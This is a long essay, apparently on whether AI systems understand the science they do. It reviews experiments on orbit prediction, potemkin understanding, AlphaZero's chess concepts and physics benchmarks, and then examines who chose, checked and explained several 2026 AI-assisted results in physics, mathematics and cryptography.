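1. List the facts that determine what happens next if Newtonian mechanics is true. For an orbit, these are the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses, which together make up the "state".
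2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and work out its value for 100 examples.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on those examples, then record what it predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of examples, starting from the original network each time.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions, and orbits in different states get different ones.

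A network that based its predictions on the state would pass this check whatever the invented quantity was. This network did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team then tried a quantity that physicists care about. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to

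*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. After further training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. According to one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

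The data or the search program could have caused this, so the team ran a control. They gave the true state to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar examples it has seen. The search program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

The experiment is good evidence that a system can predict orbits almost perfectly without relying on Newton's law. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the original task didn't reward the network for working out forces. Planets repeat their orbits, so the network could predict their positions by continuing the curve.

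Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks learn about as much as their task requires. Vafa and colleagues took networks that could name legal moves almost without error and trained them to draw the board. The networks often drew a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal as on the real one. They still seem to have learned a lot about the game. When the new task was to predict whether black or white had more pieces, earlier training on Othello moves raised one network's accuracy from 75% to 96%.

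*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. The best simple readout of a planet's position from the learned codes captured about 86% of the variation. Without a good representation of position, the network had little chance of working out distances, let alone forces.

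Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network exact coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back it could look. When it could see a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued it, much as Kepler would have done. When it could see only the last few positions, it developed internal quantities that matched Newton's forces. The reason is that over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

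*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration, which depends on gravity. Two positions aren't enough to trace out a curve, so the network has to work out the last term.

So the original failure doesn't show that neural networks in general can't find Newton's law. But limiting how far back the network could look gave it a big hint. A central assumption of Newtonian mechanics is that a planet's future depends on its present position and velocity, not on the rest of its history. The researchers supplied that assumption, much as BACON's programmers told their system to examine the sines.

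Another objection is that results from a small network trained only on coordinates tell us little about large language models. I think this is mostly right. The experiment tests whether prediction alone leads to Newton's law, but language models don't need to infer the law because it appears many times in their training text.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The masses don't change within a solar system, so multiplying each force by the square of the planet's distance gives roughly the same number. BACON's rules could have found this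 pattern if given the distances. The models could presumably state Newton's law of gravitation, but they mostly failed to recognize that it applied here.

The nearest equivalent with 2026 models is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which used invented worlds with their own physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Claude's failures all came after the first stage, which Gemini passed only once. Five trials each are too few to rank the models, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The results do suggest that large general models can sometimes work out unfamiliar physics, but as of mid-2026 often could not.

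### Defining a concept and using it

Students sometimes know a law without seeing where it applies, and exams are supposed to catch this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write bad haiku, so a teacher needs to check only one of the two. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, it may pass the exam without understanding the subject. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

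"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models first had to define each concept. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to judge whether examples fitted it, write its own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

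The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even when a model defined a concept correctly, it got about 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

For judging examples, the paper gives a failure rate of 0.55, which means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The researchers doubled the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. It is a reasonable way to compare models with guessing, but it makes the table easy to misread.

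The post's other complaint is more serious, because people also fail to apply concepts they can define. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they thought no competent person would make, but did not test people on the same tasks. Their results show a large gap between defining and using concepts in these models, but not how much larger it is than the gap in humans.

In a second, automated test, a model wrote a question, answered it, and then graded its answer in a separate conversation. In one example, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. This is inconsistent, but many people who know what a cousin is would also be confused by this question.

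The more informative test measured whether models were consistent about a concept. A model had to produce either an example or a non-example of the concept, and later classify what it had produced. GPT-4o was inconsistent about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, was inconsistent less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another model of this kind, was almost as consistent as o3-mini, but it still failed 39% of the writing tasks and about half of the editing tasks. It seems to have had a stable idea of many concepts without being able to use them reliably.

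These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with the leading models of 2026. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) ran a related test of whether models that can judge if an answer is acceptable can also list the acceptable answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 each nearly closed the gap between judging and listing on one kind of simple task, but both still had a large gap on code. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results probably understate what the models can do in normal use.

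In the test that Krenn and colleagues proposed, a machine teaches a theory to a student. Given the potemkin results, a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person, so the test's referee would also have to make the machine use the theory.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, plays chess better than any human but cannot explain anything. It learned the game only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from the network and teach them to some of the world's best players. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether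 a machine can transfer its understanding to an expert.

The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. For any position, the activity in one layer of the network is a long list of numbers, *z*. A concept is another list of the same length, *v*, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives *v* · *z*, a measure of how strongly the concept is present. The team compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a *v* such that, at each step,

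*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

and preferred lists with mostly zeros, to keep each concept simple. For plans that aim to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The search produced many candidate concepts, and the team removed most of them. They first found an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on positions from a good concept helped it much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they could reconstruct those concepts at least as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

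In the human test, four grandmasters each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results are anonymous.

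| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it possible to give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after training.

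These results are encouraging, but the experiment had no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves in general rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players are less prone to it because they look for such moves anyway. A fairer test would have included players who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess study with similar controls, in which some learners received no explanation and others received an empty one. The puzzles in the grandmaster study may also have differed in difficulty, and "correct" only meant matching AlphaZero's preferred move. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with more players or a newer system.

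Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, it isn't obvious that AlphaZero taught them. The researchers found the concepts, chose which ones to teach and picked the examples. AlphaZero supplied the moves, and the players worked out the ideas for themselves. Nobody could ask it questions, as a referee would in Krenn and colleagues' test. The study is better evidence that the network contained ideas worth learning than that it could explain them. Language models may be able to give such explanations, since *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now justify their moves in English. But given the potemkin results, someone would need to check that the justification matches the actual reason for the move.

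### Signs of understanding inside a network

Schut's team used interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to find AlphaZero's concepts. The simplest method is to train a probe, a small program, to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so it could not have copied these concepts from people and must have developed something close to them because they help with chess.

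A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether AlphaZero uses chess concepts, Schut and colleagues increased its internal activity along the direction that represents a known concept while it solved puzzles on that theme. AlphaZero found the right moves more often, which is much better evidence than a probe because it shows that the concept affects how AlphaZero plays.

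Researchers can also test whether a network still represents a concept in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested another chess network on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. One probe's accuracy at detecting a knight outpost, a strong and secure square for a knight, fell from about 84% to 72%. That probe had learned from ordinary games, but a probe trained only on Chess960 also reached just 72%. This suggests that the network itself represented the concept less clearly when the familiar patterns were missing.

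Philosophers disagree about how much such findings prove. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the findings, when interpreted through a theory of understanding, make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models only imitate patterns in text. They also stress that models use many different mechanisms in parallel, in ways that human minds do not. This may help explain the potemkin results. If one mechanism produces the definition of a rhyme scheme and another produces the poem, the first can work while the second fails.

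If researchers can find a quantity in the network, change it, and see the answer change as a theory predicts, then the network isn't just looking up stored answers. But this isn't enough for understanding. A pocket calculator has an internal state for the digit it carries, and changing that state changes the sum, yet nobody thinks the calculator understands addition. It can't do anything else with the idea. We still need tests of behaviour to find out whether a network can explain a result or use it somewhere new.

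Failing to find a concept in a network is also weak evidence that the network lacks it, because the usual probes test for simple directions and can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

### Forty-nine problems out of fifty

The strongest recent behavioural evidence comes from physics. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that its research-level problems were still "mostly unsolved" by AI. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from working physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for an average of less than $3 each.

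Astra at first seemed to have done worse. When the researchers looked into several of its answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either, and the intended solution did not strictly follow the terms of the question.

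The test can detect when a model finds the right source but does not see which parts of it still hold. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which changes some of the formulas. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight GLM 5.3, found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas. Astra solved this problem and almost all the others in the collection. To do so, it had to choose suitable methods in many specialised fields and adapt them correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it can only repeat what it has read.

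Memory clearly helped, though. Astra solved 46 problems without web access, including some that a person could not have read without looking up the notation. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This doesn't make the answers less correct, and human experts rely on memory too. But many of the problems were variations on published work, so the new context was often very similar to an old one.

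The researchers also ran each test only once and checked only the final answers, which were mostly numbers. Krenn and colleagues' first condition instead requires seeing roughly what will happen without doing the exact calculation. Nobody asked Astra to predict whether an answer would go up or down if one of the quantities changed, or to explain why.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five models 43 problems that changed the assumptions of existing theories and asked what would follow. They graded each part of a solution separately to look more closely at the reasoning. Without tools, the models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems completely. Tools helped most models, but the models still made conceptual mistakes and left out steps.

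The difference from Astra's 98% may come from the stricter grading, the choice of models, the problems themselves or, partly, mistakes in the reference solutions. Chandra's team found several such mistakes even in solutions by experts. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations and near-perfect performance by the models.

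TheoPhysEval makes it risky to apply the older experiments' conclusions to current systems, although it doesn't refute those experiments, which tested different models on different tasks. In 2025, it was reasonable to say that language models could state far more than they could use. For well-defined calculations in theoretical physics, this is no longer true of the best models.

### Problems that people chose

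In all these experiments, people decided what was worth knowing. Vafa's team chose force as the quantity to look for, and Mancoridis's team chose the 32 concepts. AlphaZero evaluates which moves are worth considering, but the rules of chess define success, and AlphaZero had no part in deciding which of its ideas would interest a grandmaster.

TheoPhysEval contains hardly any answers that would matter much to physics, because Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them. Even the mistakes found in the experts' solutions don't show that Astra noticed anything important, since it answered without seeing those solutions. The researchers compared the answers, saw that the disagreement was worth investigating, and asked the experts to check.

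A good physicist who gets stuck will often find a simpler problem that is just as interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are not good at this. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated too much on details that a physicist might find dull. These are impressions of the agents' research taste, which the team did not measure, and they accept that other researchers may have had different experiences.

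## What the records of 2026 discoveries show

In real research, unlike in these experiments, someone has to keep deciding what is worth knowing, and a good record can show who did. There were many discoveries to examine in 2026, but far fewer good records. djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, when the most in any previous year was four. OpenAI's October release covered 372 open problems, but Leech and colleagues found that the company had published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

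More is known about four other discoveries: a formula in particle physics, a counterexample to a conjecture in geometry, a weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People chose all four problems, but their share of the rest of the work varied.

| | Gluon formula (February) | Unit distances (May) | HAWK weakness (July) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
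|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Physicists | Erdős, then OpenAI | Anthropic | Alpöge |
| Who or what established the answer? | An OpenAI model, then the physicists | Outside mathematicians | Claude's tests, then researchers | Proof checkers and volunteers |
| Who explained why it holds? | The physicists | Outside mathematicians | Anthropic's researchers | Nobody fully, so far |
| Who saw what it was good for? | Physicists | Outside mathematicians | Cryptographers, in advance | Mathematicians, in advance |
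| Who took the next step? | The physicists, with GPT-5.2 | Mathematicians | Anthropic, with Claude | Anthropic staff, with Claude |

### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to work out how likely gluons are to interact in a particular way. In textbooks, there is an argument that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity (one of its two possible spin orientations) and all the others have positive helicity. But the argument applies only when the gluons' directions and energies aren't specially aligned. According to *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), physicists had already conjectured that the amplitude might not be zero in some special cases.

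OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that four physicists, one of whom also worked for OpenAI, calculated the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons in a special alignment. The complexity of their expressions grew faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified the expressions, found a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-5.2 then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula, and proved it.

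A follow-up paper on gravitons, the particles that carry gravity, illustrates how much simpler such expressions can become. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), writing out the five-particle amplitude in full produces 44 terms. In one special region, it reduces to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

where each pair of digits in brackets stands for a number calculated from the momenta of those two particles.

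The physicists checked the gluon formula against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that they spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

Like BACON with the planets, GPT-5.2 Pro found a compact formula that fitted cases people had worked out. Its task was much harder, because it had to simplify long algebraic expressions, and BACON could not have proved anything. But the physicists had already seen that the textbook argument had a gap and that the amplitude in that gap was worth calculating.

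The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years, told OpenAI that the formula might matter because simple formulas in this field often lead to deeper structures. He had long suspected that computers could take over the search for such formulas, and thought this example was especially well suited to AI. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) called the result genuinely new but questioned how far the method would generalise.

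The physicists extended the work to gravitons with GPT-5.2's help. OpenAI's announcement includes no prompts or transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the model suggested the extension. Even if it did, that would be weak evidence of understanding, because gravitons are an obvious next case for anyone who knows the field.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. A finer grid can give more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point far from the edge is exactly one unit from 12 others. Four of them are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other,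 since 3² + 4² = 5².

Grids based on numbers with more such sums of squares do better still, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these. In his best grids, the number of pairs grows like *n* raised to a power slightly above 1, and the power gets closer to 1 as *n* increases. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models found arrangements with at least

*n*^(1 + δ)

pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. Because δ doesn't shrink as *n* grows, these arrangements eventually beat the grids by as large a factor as you like.

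Erdős's grids can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more unit distances. It showed that suitable systems exist by using results that algebraic number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for a question about points in a plane.

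Poincaré valued this kind of unexpected connection most in mathematics. The number theorist Arul Shankar took the proof as evidence that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt calling the result the first an AI produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. None of the proof's ingredients was new, but the same is true of many good human proofs.

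The model had no part in choosing the problem. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems, and this one was already among the best known in its field. Erdős had offered a prize for it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had also built a website of Erdős's problems and, where Erdős had been ambiguous, worked out the most sensible version of the question (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The original proof gave no value for δ, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that it could be 0.014. In the companion paper, Bloom answered "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, because the proof showed that number theory had much more to offer on such questions than they had suspected. He expected number theorists to start looking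 at other open problems in discrete geometry. Epoch AI notes that the result has since added deep theorems from number theory to combinatorialists' tools.

Bloom's comment clearly shows him recognising significance, because he looked past the conjecture to what the method might do elsewhere and said who should act on it. No comparable comment from the model has become public. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working on a problem, but whoever abridged it may have cut such a comment. OpenAI then ran its models on the same problem with different amounts of computing to see how often they succeeded. To test whether the model recognised the significance of its result, it would have been more useful to ask it where else the method might work, or to let it continue and see whether it raised the matter itself.

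OpenAI made a similar distinction, writing that AI can help search, suggest and verify, but "people choose the problems that matter", interpret the results and decide what to ask next. That describes what happened in this case, but OpenAI gives no reason to think it must always be so.

### Finding a weakness in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK is a signature scheme meant to stay secure against quantum computers, and was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. No one was yet using HAWK to protect real data.

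The attack depends on a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

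Two copies of the model looked into the idea that became the attack. One dismissed it as infeasible, while the other kept working and found how to use it. They exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. The second copy showed a little research taste by judging that the idea deserved more effort after the first had given up on it. Anthropic has not published the prompts or the model's reasoning for HAWK, so readers can't check why the second copy made that judgment.

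Neither copy of the model had to work out what to look for or why the symmetry would matter. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could use it in an attack, but they had not settled whether HAWK had one that could be found.

Anthropic did publish its prompts and a chain of thought for a second result, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Academics study such versions to learn how secure the full cipher is. Claude at first called AES the "most-studied block cipher in existence", said there was nothing easy to find, and suggested a different target. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas.

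Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography. One asked for new attacks that weren't simple, one refused another request to change the cipher, and one repeated that the goal was something hard to find. Claude then found the main idea behind an attack at least 200 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind, though still far too slow to be practical.

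These messages show that Claude needed little technical help but would have abandoned a worthwhile project if the researcher had let it. It seems to have known that AES was important, but it underestimated its own ability. Human researchers often make the same mistake, and choosing problems well depends on avoiding it as well as on knowing which answers would matter.

The published chain of thought covers the session in which Claude had the main idea. Claude reviewed what earlier copies had found, proposed and rejected several possibilities, and settled on one. It tested the idea and wrote a report that later copies used to develop the attack. At least within the project, Claude recognised that this idea was better than the others and acted on it, though the researcher had set the goal and a faster attack was easy to recognise as progress.

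Checking the AES result took two researchers nearly a month because the attack requires too much computation to run. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because Claude's demonstration could be run from start to finish. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, described the two results as "very different in quality". Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, agreed with them on when to announce it, and extended the search to other ciphers.

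### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge had hoped to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, when he began learning the tools he thought he would need. In November he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He says he found the proof "working with Claude". By his account, he had seen two ideas work together in a much simpler setting and guided the work towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then took over more of the mathematics and, he says in a line McBurnett quotes, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

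Alpöge was impressed, for example, that Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Theta lifts are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. He expected the length of the chain to astonish other mathematicians. If he remembers correctly, Claude made a choice about how to proceed that the rest of the proof depended on.

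Another important step began when Alpöge read the work of a different AI system. OpenAI's results included an argument about Siegel zeros, hypothetical numbers that would violate a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he immediately recognised in it part of a method that the mathematician Stepanov had used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis, and the final proof descends from that method. The argument could have looked redundant because another method gave a stronger result, and Alpöge praised the people at OpenAI for their taste in including it. On his account, a person recognised why the AI-generated argument was valuable, and the reason had little to do with the result it proved.

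All of this is Alpöge's recollection, supplemented by a timeline that Claude compiled. He admits that he paraphrased Claude's summary in places where he lacked the expertise to judge it. He had written a longer account of the search, but a mathematician he trusted advised him to get to the point. No prompts or transcripts have appeared, so nobody else can check which ideas came from whom.

Proof checkers have confirmed the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on Alpöge's memory. But as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard observed, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

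Mathematicians have since made some progress on that. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a shorter version that Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same theorems, so much of the original length evidently had nothing to do with the difficulty of the mathematics. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that there is also a paper in ordinary language, which Alpöge has not released. It is about 60,000 pages long, though Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 and later called that figure a joke.

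Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is also writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. AI systems are therefore helping to explain the proof as well as find it. That doesn't settle whether they understand it, because Rubinstein decides what the guide has to explain and whether an explanation is good enough.

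The dispute over whether a proof must be intelligible now affects a $1 million prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute won't award its prize for solving the problem until mathematicians understand the proof.

No one needed to understand the proof to see why the theorem was useful. Mathematicians had spent more than a century proving results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption. Any proof would have had this effect, including one from a system that did not understand what a prime number was.

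### Problems that come with their importance attached

When an AI system works on a famous open problem, people have already explained why the problem matters. Erdős had explained why he wanted to know about unit distances, and cryptographers had explained what a symmetry in HAWK would allow. A system with no idea that people cared about either problem could have produced the same answer, so even an impressive solution can't show that the system recognised its importance.

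This also limits what we can learn from counts of solved problems. djbinder ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, which measures how much attention people had already given them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 in its release. The company has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. These figures are good evidence that AI can answer hard questions when people supply them.

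The same release included solutions to 90 of the 500 problems on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models helped to rank. The models compared pairs of problems and judged which was more important, using criteria such as fame and a solution's likely effect on other fields. So models can judge importance when asked. But mathematicians have written about the problems on the list, often at length, and a model could rank many of them by repeating what it had read.

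Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, for example by asking for an extremely distant digit of pi, but that hardly any of them would teach us anything. He worries that mathematicians are using up the good ones. If he is right, AI systems that can solve problems but not recognise good ones will become less useful as good problems grow scarce, however well they solve them.

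Long proofs require some choices that a list of problems can't supply. One of OpenAI's October papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain general kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two new theorems from the same release. If the model proved them because it saw that they would help, it recognised the significance of an intermediate result, much as Alpöge did with the argument about Siegel zeros. But OpenAI may simply have posed the three problems separately. The prompts and a full record of the attempts would show which happened.

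Even the first possibility would be limited recognition, because a theorem that helps to reach a known goal has an obvious use. Recognizing that a result matters is harder when it doesn't help with the task at hand. Röntgen did this when he left his planned work to find out why a screen was glowing.

### A result that nobody asked for

One public record comes fairly close to this. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published in August 2026, three months before Alpöge's proof, describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found something else in the attempt.

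The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. No one could prove this, so mathematicians tried to show that at least a fixed proportion of those zeros were on the line. Over several decades they raised that proportion to 41.6%, and Claude then raised it to 67.2%.

Claude tried 650 ideas in its first attempt, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the main ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

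Once it had the new bound, Claude used copies of itself to look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof and wrote a shorter account for experts.

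Sumner had not asked for this bound, but Claude treated it as worth checking, reporting and showing to an expert, which fits the definition of recognising significance reasonably well. The search for earlier papers is particularly good evidence, because there is little reason to check whether a result is new unless you think it would matter if it were.

But the importance of the result was easy to measure. Mathematicians had been trying to increase this same percentage for decades, so a system that had read their papers only needed to compare 67.2 with 41.6 to identify the result as important. AM's focus on numbers with unusually many divisors was in one respect a better example of judging importance, since AM had no record to beat.

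Language models also often offer to write things up, whether or not there is much to write about. To tell whether Claude was exercising judgement or following a habit, you would have to know how it treated its less interesting findings. If it proposed a paper whenever an argument held together, its proposal here is little evidence that it saw this result as important. Anthropic has released detailed transcripts, so other researchers could count how often Claude flagged something and how often it was right. That would be more useful than searching the transcripts for more remarks that look wise in hindsight.

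There is also some doubt about how well Claude placed its result in the existing literature. In its first announcement, Anthropic credited four mathematicians with the recent work that the proof mainly relied on. Within days, Claude revised its paper to clarify the proof and add more historical context, and Anthropic added an earlier contributor, Aryan, to the announcement. It isn't clear whether Claude, the staff or both had left Aryan out. Checking that a theorem is new doesn't show how much of the idea behind it is new, so a model could easily get more credit for originality than it deserves.

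Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof in November made the bound obsolete by showing that all the zeros are on the line. Any lasting importance of the August result will therefore have to come from its method. Alpöge and Furman's colleagues singled out Claude's decision to treat two kinds of zeros together as the step that made the method work, but Claude's request for an expert to check the proof does not show that it saw any further use for this step.

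### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December

In December, people had to judge the consequences of a discovery much more dangerous than the weakness in HAWK. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and correcting a programming mistake won't remove them.

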